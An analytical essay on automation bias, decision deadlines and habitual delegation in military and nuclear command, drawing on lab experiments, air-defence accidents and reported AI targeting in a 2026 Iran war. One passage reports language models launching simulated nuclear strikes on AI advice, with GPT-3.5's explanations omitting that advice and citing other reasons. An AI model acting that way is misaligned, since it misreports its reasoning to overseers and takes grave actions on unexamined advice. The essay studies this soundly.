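In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position similar to Stanislav Petrov's. Each person read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, and had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Every crisis came with 25 warning indicators. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, though Tao had manipulated its contents.

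After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were reliable in all four for one group, but for another it made one obvious mistake, rating the risk very high in a crisis that looked safe. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

In that crisis, 31.4% of people with the consistently reliable AI launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail once. These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, which add up to 113, so the main result probably depends on about eight extra people launching. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between the reliable-AI and no-AI groups runs from roughly 5 to 41 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but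 could be small or very large.

Participants knew that the AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators they could see. Still, someone who had watched it get four crises right, and had less than two minutes to read everything, might reasonably suspect that it had weighed the indicators better. Across all the crises, people tended to launch when they thought an attack was more than about 61% likely, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% would have been above that threshold.

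The group that saw a failure had just as much to read in just as little time, so the wish to save effort cannot easily explain why they stopped deferring. Belief in the machine's competence explains it better. (Whether training can reliably protect real operators in this way is another matter.)

About one participant in eleven launched on mild evidence with no AI to encourage them, so some were surely not treating the decision as they would a real one. The absolute rates therefore mean little. Comparing the three groups is more informative, because all of them included such people.

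Tao also put the same crises to two language models, running each ten times per condition. In the test crisis, without AI advice, neither model launched. With consistently reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but GPT-3.5's explanations are still notable. In five of its nine launches, they left out the advice and cited the mild indicators as the reason for the strike.

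### Is it the machine, or would any adviser do?

Tao's experiment had no group with a human adviser, according to the summary. A confident intelligence officer who had been right four times might have swayed people just as much. In that case the experiment would have measured deference to advice in general rather than to machine advice in particular.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, made this comparison in a different setting. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in command exercises with help from either a robot or a human adviser in the same role. They then considered an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million. After making a first choice, each cadet received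 a written recommendation from the same adviser to keep total deaths as low as possible.

Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice (48.8%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (47.6%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. About half of the 30 ended with their original choice.

The near-equality is imprecise, because with groups this small a true difference of 25 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so changing one's choice was not an error. But in the study, future officers did change decisions about millions of deaths on a machine's advice, and changed them again when the same machine recommended something else.

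The aircraft experiments also suggest that whether advice comes from an AI or a human matters less than how good it appears to be. West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and they responded almost the same way to AI and human advisers. In the nine-country survey, the human analyst was more persuasive than the AI when both were described as well tested, but the AI was more persuasive when both were described as still in testing.

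Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone, or anything, that seems competent. People may still act on a machine's wrong advice, but less of the danger can be blamed on machines if an equally mistaken human analyst might have caused many of the same errors.

### Soldiers who discounted the machine

The largest experimental study of soldiers found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the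 information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is important evidence because legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends. But it compares trust in officers with trust in software, whereas automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Participants could have trusted the officers more than the software and still have trusted both too much. Closing the gap with more information is an improvement only if the software is accurate enough to justify the extra trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some explanations, especially simplistic or mentally demanding ones, make misplaced trust more likely. Shereshevsky warns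 against reading too much into a single study.

Dobos and colleagues found neither over-reliance nor any benefit. In August and September 2024, 81 Australian trainee officers watched short video clips as if they were controlling a remote weapon that protected soldiers on patrol. When an unknown person walked into view, the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

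The estimates were imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned participants that labels might be wrong, and participants could watch the person for themselves. Still, ignoring the labels may have been unwise. In one set of clips, participants were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and an accurate label might have prevented that mistake if they had used it.

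In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The survey varied the features of hypothetical systems to estimate how much each feature affected trust. Officers trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary (Lushenko, 2024), reports that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival.

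Lushenko argues that these attitudes contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. They suggest that officers think about the design of such systems, but they are much weaker evidence of what an officer would do when given a particular recommendation and little time to decide. Few of the drone volunteers, for example, would have said beforehand that they planned to follow a robot that was guessing.

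### Why the results disagree

The experiments gave people very different reasons to trust themselves or the machine, and the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What people could check for themselves | What they knew about the machine | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a briefly shown image | It was fallible, but they never learned when it was wrong | Answers reversed after the machine disagreed |
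| Tao | 25 indicators in 105 seconds | It had been right four times, or had failed once | Launches with and without AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide | It was well tested or still in testing | Switches towards wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | A video of the person | Its labels might be wrong | Correct decisions with right, wrong or no labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Details of a proposed strike | It was targeting software | Approvals compared with a human source |

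The results roughly fit the rule that people should switch to the adviser's answer when it seems more likely to be right than their own. The drone volunteers had only a shaky memory to rely on and deferred to the machine most of the time. The Australian trainees could see the person in front of them and ignored the labels.

Some of the apparent aversion may be reluctance to kill. In the Israeli experiments, accepting the machine's information meant approving a strike, so a cautious participant would look distrustful. But that cannot be the whole explanation. In Tao's experiment, accepting the machine's advice meant starting a nuclear war, and nearly a third of people did it, perhaps because a pre-emptive strike felt like self-defence.

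How often the machine is right also affects which error is more common. Suppose a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 950 are right, and its users reject 10% of the right advice and accept half of the wrong advice. They will make 95 errors of aversion and 25 of commission. The counts alone would make distrust seem the bigger problem, even though these users accept half of the wrong advice.

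The proportions are reversed for warnings of nuclear attack. Nearly all of these warnings are false, so when people misjudge one, it will almost always be by believing it.

### From the laboratory to a missile warning

The experiments are good evidence that people *may* act on a machine's wrong advice. Ordinary adults often did, and cadets did at least occasionally. But the rates found in these studies cannot be used to calculate the chance of accidental nuclear war, because none of the studies tested a missile-warning crew with its own equipment, or a president.

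The volunteers also faced no real consequences. Tao suggests that automation bias might be weaker in a real crisis, because people would make more effort and leaders may be more reluctant than survey participants to use nuclear weapons. But leaders would also be under far greater stress. They might depend on a system that processed thousands of indicators they could not read and that had never failed them in years of use. It is hard to say which factors would have the larger effect.

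Laboratory machines also warn about common events. Around half of the places in the drone task contained enemies, but no duty officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on a display. NORAD's officers went through thousands of false or harmless warnings in 18 months, which gave them far more practice at doubting a machine than Tao's participants got from one failure. That experience may partly explain why the old system was safer than its equipment alone.

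Most of these volunteers decided alone, whereas a missile warning goes through several people. This should reduce errors if each of them checks it separately. If three officers each had a 10% chance of accepting a false warning and judged it independently, all three would accept it only one time in a thousand. But officers on a conference call hear one another's opinions and may be looking at the same output, so the chance that all three accept it could be much closer to 10%.

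Kahn and colleagues note that harm can also occur without any individual showing automation bias, if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Something similar happened at Strategic Air Command in June 1980, when officers who doubted the computer still sent crews to their bombers. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

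The effect of time pressure is uncertain too. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Tao gave everyone the same 105 seconds. Neither experiment can show how many of the people who followed the machine would have caught its mistake if they had been given another ten minutes.

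## How short decision times increase dependence on machines

A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15. If the president wants to launch American missiles before the attack destroys them, his officers have to detect and assess the attack, brief him and send his order within that time.

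### Where the thirty minutes go

Officials have published few timings for these steps. The National Security Archive's collection includes one from 1961, when the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a 2019 study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues say only that the president would have "a limited number of minutes".

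Most of the detail about these decision times comes from outside government. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that the president's briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, and he may then have six minutes or less to decide. A 1975 report by the research organisation RAND estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after his decision.

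The table combines these figures into one possible time budget, in minutes. Two rows are assumptions, and only the flight times come from a current government source.

| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | Congressional Research Service, rounded |
| Detection and first report | −2 | −2 | Assumption |
| Officers assess the warning | −6 | −6 | Approximate time the November 1979 conference took |
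| President and advisers join the call | −3 | −3 | Assumption |
| Briefing | −0.5 | −0.5 | Blair's shortest case |
| Order goes out, missiles launch and climb | −7 | −7 | RAND's 1975 estimate |
| Left for the president's judgement | 11.5 | −3.5 | |

The result for a Russian missile is close to the "less than 10 minutes" that the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts. A submarine attack leaves no time, so someone would have to shorten or skip a step. That matters most if the target is Washington, because the president could be dead before any missiles reached the silos.

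These numbers are uncertain. A Cold War contractor's study allowed 11 minutes just for the launch crews to receive, check and carry out the order. Blair, who had served on such a crew, said it took three at most. The two estimates differ by at least eight minutes, which is about as long as the president might have to think.

### How a summary becomes the evidence

A president with ten minutes to decide cannot inspect infrared readings or radar tracks, so he has to rely on a summary. Chambers and colleagues note that having less time makes it harder to combine the missile data with intelligence reports and other information. They favour a visual display for the president, which the Air Force was developing in 2019, because it could convey the situation faster than a voice call. It probably could, but a clear picture of approaching missiles may also make a doubtful detection look certain.

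Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast and slow thinking to explain why people depend more on machines when they have little time to decide. People in a hurry tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect whatever is missing. A machine's answer can also act as an anchor, so later judgements stay close to it even when people try to think for themselves.

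There is also little time for a second opinion. The alarm of 3 June 1980 took 32 minutes to resolve, longer than a missile's flight from Russia. Blair writes that during exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Chambers and colleagues write that most of the likely advisers have practiced the procedure very little. An adviser who joins the call may know only what is in the same summary.

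Waiting can then start to look like the riskier choice. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* what the country loses by waiting if it is real, and *W* what it loses by launching if it is not. Launching has the lower expected loss only if

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (W + L)

If starting a war by mistake is 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, the president should be more than 99% sure that an attack is under way before he launches. If he thinks the two are equally bad, he only needs to be more than 50% sure. A deadline can make waiting seem worse. A president who hears that he will lose his missiles and perhaps his whole chain of command in six minutes may think waiting is so harmful that a machine's estimate of a 70% chance of attack is enough to justify launching. But the harm of waiting should include only how much worse it would be to launch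 later, with whatever survives, than to launch now. For the United States, that difference is usually much smaller than it sounds, because its submarines at sea would survive.

Haste also makes the president more dependent on whoever drew up his options, because he has no time to ask for others. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which the political scientist Sharon Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list of options included not launching. When it wasn't listed, some people who would have preferred not to launch apparently didn't think of refusing.

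*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a related experiment with 2,957 American adults, who imagined a costly ground war against Iran. They first chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on their group. When they later saw both strikes together, the smaller one gained support because it looked better beside the larger one, according to Scientific American. Neither experiment tested time pressure, but both suggest that a decision aid could influence a president through the options it lists, even if all its facts were right.

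Blair calls the pressure on the president "jamming" and argues that the procedure strongly favours a quick launch. Chambers and colleagues partly disagree, reporting that the conference scripts had become more conversational and the training less focused on a massive attack.

Calling the president sooner can relieve the time pressure, but the evidence is weaker at that point. Blair writes that no false alarm reached the president during the Cold War, but that in the decade or so before 2018 presidents heard several times about ambiguous threats that were still in progress.

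### Built-in and chosen time pressure

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish *inherent* from *induced* scarcity of time. Time is inherently scarce in missile warning because the missile's flight time limits how long people have to decide. An adversary can shorten that time. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) points to hypersonic weapons, which are fast and unpredictable. Chambers and colleagues found that American warning sensors were poorly placed to track them.

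In the induced case, commanders set the pace. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Their evidence comes from investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on anonymous military sources. One source said software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person the software had marked was male. Reviewers reportedly felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

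If these accounts are right, no incoming missile forced reviewers to decide in 20 seconds. Reviewing 100 targets for ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, so three reviewers could do it in a day. A proper legal review might take much longer, but a force can also approve fewer targets. Conventional war does have some unavoidable deadlines, since some targets move and soldiers under fire may have only seconds to act. But where commanders have chosen the pace, they can slow it down without better technology or an adversary's consent.

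### Does AI buy time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would give leaders more time to think. Clingendael Spectator, for example, describes a well-functioning system as an adviser that could provide more accurate information in less time. But the missile's flight time limits the gain. Chambers and colleagues write that even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". In the budget above, instant detection and assessment would save eight minutes. That would still be valuable, because in the submarine case it would give the president four and a half minutes instead of a shortfall.

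Amoroso and colleagues call it an illusion that AI would give leaders more time to decide, because someone has to check its answer, and checking takes longer when the system's reasoning is hard to follow. Suppose software cuts the assessment from six minutes to one. If officers spend four minutes comparing its result with the radar and satellite data, the president gains one minute, but if they spend seven, he loses two. If they don't check at all, he gains all five minutes but is in effect relying on the software alone to determine whether there is an attack.

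Their objection is strong against software that replaces the existing analysis but weaker against software that runs beside it. A separate team, or an older program with fixed rules, could examine the same sensor readings while the AI does. The check would then add very little time unless the two disagreed, and a disagreement would be useful information.

Even when machines save time, people don't necessarily use it to think. Chambers and colleagues want to use it to consult advisers and weigh options. That is feasible in missile warning, since launching five minutes earlier gains little if the missiles would have left their silos in time anyway. In targeting, there may be no point beyond which more speed gains little, and commanders can use every saved minute for more strikes, as they apparently did in Gaza and as American forces may have done in the 2026 war with Iran. Whether people get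 more time to think therefore depends largely on whether procedures reserve the saved minutes for them and on what superiors reward. It also depends on the adversary, who may use similar technology to attack faster.

Larger time savings are possible before any launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend watching more closely for signs that an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons, which could give leaders extra time to plan. They consider false positives tolerable because the result would be preparation and discussion, not a launch. AI could help to sift that intelligence, though this is the task with the fewest real examples for it to learn from.

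### Playing president in virtual reality

Researchers simulate false attacks because they cannot put a real president through one. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains the transcripts of a virtual-reality study named after the card that carries the president's codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

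Each participant plays a president who learns of an incoming nuclear strike. The scenario allows 15 minutes to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, and the participant's part lasts seven or eight minutes. Advisers offer three options for retaliation, and the participant can also choose not to respond.

Two-thirds of participants launched even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false, according to *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner. An earlier news report, republished by the research society ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, suggests a higher proportion. In it, Weiner's co-designer Moritz Kütt said that "only very few" had decided not to respond. The two accounts may cover different groups of players. Weiner said in the news report that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide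 anyway.

The two-thirds launch rate is troubling, and it fits the idea that a deadline can make people act on evidence they know is weak. But it doesn't isolate the deadline's effect, because we don't know how many of the same people would have waited if they had had an hour, or if the menu had listed waiting beside the three strikes. The players also knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched to see what happened. A real president might be much more reluctant or frightened than they were.

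### Can a president simply wait?

The deadline is also a policy choice. The missile's flight time is fixed, but the president has to decide in that time only if he wants to launch before the missile lands. A critique from inside the Carter administration granted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Blair would eliminate the silo missiles along with launch on warning, and rely on submarines that can wait months for an order.

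The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes a milder proposal called "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation during the attack, but the military would not carry it out until a set hour. This would presumably leave time to cancel the order if the warning proved false.

Chambers and colleagues considered abandoning prompt launch and advised against it. If Russian planners were confident of destroying the silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, they might hope to leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. Prompt launch undermines that plan because the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. If the United States gave up the option, adversaries and allies would know it. The opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing credited forces at the ready with having deterred a massive attack.

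The option to launch quickly may have helped deter an attack, but American submarines were at sea for most of the same period, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of how much the option added. Chambers and colleagues think Russia could almost certainly not destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became much better at finding submarines, so the extra deterrence seems fairly small at present. They also judge the chance of a massive American launch at a non-existent attack to be "extremely low". Deciding whether to keep the option means comparing two very small risks that nobody has measured, and a breakthrough in tracking submarines could change the answer.

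Ending launch on warning would not remove every deadline. Chambers and colleagues think a president is most likely to face a nuclear decision after an adversary has used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, when the pressure to respond would build over hours or days. That would leave time to question a machine's assessment, though perhaps not to resolve every doubt. Even if the United States decided to wait, Russia's leaders would still face any deadline set by their own plans.

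## How military organisations delegate judgement by habit

A deadline can force people to rely on a machine. They can also come to rely on it slowly, over years in which nobody is in a hurry and nobody decides to put the machine in charge. A tool that an armed force brought in as advice can end up settling questions in four steps:

1. The tool proves reliable, so people check it less.
2. The organisation writes procedures that assume the tool is right.
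3. Commanders cut the staff who could check it, or those staff lose the skill through lack of practice.
4. Overruling the tool becomes harder to defend than obeying it.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In the US Army's Patriot missile units, investigators documented trust that grew from past success and rules that encouraged that trust. Staff cuts and fading skills are also documented, but armed forces often cut staff for other reasons. The claim that overruling a tool becomes harder to defend is mostly an inference from how organisations assign blame. None of the cases below clearly went through all four steps in order, so the full sequence is only a plausible reconstruction.

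The best evidence of fading skills comes from airlines. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for a Georgetown University research centre, describes the concern after the crash that pilots had become too dependent on automation. Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives pilots less practice at handling the difficult moments when they have to take over.

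### Bias or a bad rule?

An officer who obeys a rule to trust the machine is not showing automation bias. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the senior people who made the rule. One way to distinguish obedience from automation bias is to imagine replacing the officer with someone who trusts the machine exactly as much as its reliability warrants. If the rules would have made that person do the same thing, the problem is the rules, as with Strategic Air Command's bomber alerts in 1980.

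Training can help people who trust a machine too much, but it does little for people who doubt the machine and have orders to follow its recommendations anyway.

Both problems are often present. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 postmasters because of a faulty accounting system that contained no AI. Staff believed the computer despite substantial evidence against it, and the organisation accepted more readily that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

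### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar automation. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify them as hostile. In their most automatic modes, both can fire without a human order, while a person watches and can stop them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the two services have used them.

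| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it consisted of rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction |
| Best-known accidents | Two attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, with three deaths | The destruction of an airliner in 1988, with 290 deaths |

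The Army had a reason for its default, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. But a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission in Iraq. Crews had also learned from the guidance, their drills and Patriot's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War to react fast and trust the system "without question".

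In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in a semi-automatic mode and could not fire until a person confirmed the target. Operators confirmed targets that the system had misidentified. Operators whose trust in the system matched its reliability could have refused, so automation bias was part of the problem. But the Army had trained them to accept the system's identifications, and telling them to be more careful would not have changed the drills or the guidance.

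The Navy's practice looks safer as written, yet its worst accident killed far more people. We can learn very little about which approach is better from one or two accidents per service without knowing how many aircraft each system handled correctly. The 1991 manual also came three years after the Navy shot down the airliner, so some of its caution may be a lesson from that disaster. Under the manual's own default, the crew must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the right identification signal.

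### What the *Vincennes* crew got wrong

The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The West Point study describes the case as algorithm aversion, relying on *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which states that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The official record does not support this. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to do that. He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. Aegis did measure the airliner's course and altitude accurately, and its data showed the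 aircraft climbing.

The crew made two mistakes with these data. First, an operator queried the aircraft's transponder and got, only once, a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending a different code, and the military signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield that the airliner had just left. The operator had initially aimed the query at the airfield, and the area it covered stayed fixed unless somebody moved it by hand. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

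The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last minute or so, a member of the air-defence team repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found no logical explanation. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, that the crew confused the airliner's computer track number with another aircraft's.

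The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without glancing at the console in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had always been reliable. The large shared display could not show altitude in real time, so the captain would have had to look elsewhere to catch the error. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had known about the aircraft for only about four minutes, and made his final decision in less than one.

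Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an attacker could also have been climbing and the aircraft was not answering warnings. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a default category had largely determined how the captain would treat the aircraft before anyone misread a screen.

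The crew misread some accurate data and put too much trust in one stray signal and in each other. The case is good evidence that correct information on a screen may not reach the person who decides. It is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had given no verdict for the crew to overrule.

### Is it safer to obey?

The investigation also offers some evidence about how the military assigns blame. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure for passing on a false report without making sure that it was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because he did not think the officer culpable, and the defence secretary agreed, so the officer kept a clean record.

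Holding fire carried risks of its own. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before, and commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. A captain who held fire and lost his ship would have faced serious questions about why he waited.

This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that obeying a warning is easier to defend than ignoring one. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that ignoring a warning could be easier to defend, because people generally blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the job. A targeting analyst who removes a doubtful building from a list may never have to justify it, whereas an officer whose duty is to protect a ship or warn of an attack may find it very hard to justify ignoring an alarm.

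### Looking for signs of war every two weeks

The Soviet Union's Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, delegated judgement to a checklist. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling its officers in 1981 that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, although he had no evidence that NATO intended one.

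In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, how much blood was in storage, and what church leaders were doing. They also had to watch the institutions that would take part in a nuclear war and report at least every two weeks. Some items, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed real preparations, but many would have been very poor indicators.

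A long list of weak signs produces alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a station watches 20 independent signs, and each has a 10% chance of looking suspicious in any fortnight for some innocent reason. The chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so an officer who reported honestly would send something worrying in most fortnights. Headquarters could correct for this only if it knew how often the same signs appeared in quiet years.

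The orders and the reporting schedule are on record, but we can only infer that they made the reports more alarming than the facts justified. The inference is reasonable because Andropov had told his officers what to look for and which error to avoid. Some insiders had similar doubts. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote that the system needed revision and worried about "the problem of not getting deceived". Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet military strategist, said after the Cold War that the KGB may have overstated the tension because it exaggerated what it did not understand.

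Danilevich recalled that the period was frightening but that the General Staff, which had its own sources, felt no immediate threat. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed nuclear war, some Soviet missile forces went on combat alert but did not get close to a launch, according to a general who served with them. The General Staff's separate information seems to have kept the KGB's alarm in proportion. That was fortunate because RYaN, in the National Security Archive's interpretation, was meant to give Moscow time to strike first.

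### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Modern targeting software can make this kind of watching much faster. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff choose and approve targets. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. These were two units in different decades, so the Army did not necessarily dismiss 1,980 people. Many of the 2,000 may have spent their time moving information between systems, and replacing that work loses nothing. But some of them might have noticed,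 while handling a file, that a photograph was old or that two records disagreed. A planner who counts only how many targets a team produces would not notice if those checks were lost.

The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model, Claude, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war, said that people made the final decisions. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the exact use of Maven as unclear, and outsiders still know little about the details.

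American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 people working around the clock had checked 1,000 targets in a day, each target would have got less than half an hour of one person's time. This is an illustration rather than an estimate of what happened, because Central Command surely had more staff than that and had prepared many of the targets earlier.

### The school in Minab

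On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though counts differ. The Pentagon investigated, and its findings reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in October that the report would be withheld until after the November elections. Most of what is public therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the full report could change this account.

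The error behind the Minab school strike was reportedly years old. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football field the year after. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

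Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the officials' other explanations for the error. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finish the target lists, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some people at Central Command also relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

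If the officials are right, this was delegation by habit. Staff assumed that Maven was already checking the intelligence, so they relied on it to verify targets without anyone having to decide that it should. Its maker considered that checking to be the government's job.

How much Maven contributed is still disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that Maven recommended the site, but quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a person made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, since a person can approve what software recommends.

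In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified civilians in 2021. Armed forces can make such mistakes without AI. Planners using the same database without Maven might well have made the same mistake at Minab, though a slower process would have given someone more time to look at a recent photograph.

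The staff cuts don't fit the four steps neatly either. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth asked top commanders in 2025 about cutting the programme for reducing civilian harm. All of them wanted to keep it, and he cut it anyway. The military lost people who might have caught an error, but it lost them because of a political choice, and there is no sign that anybody thought software had made them unnecessary.

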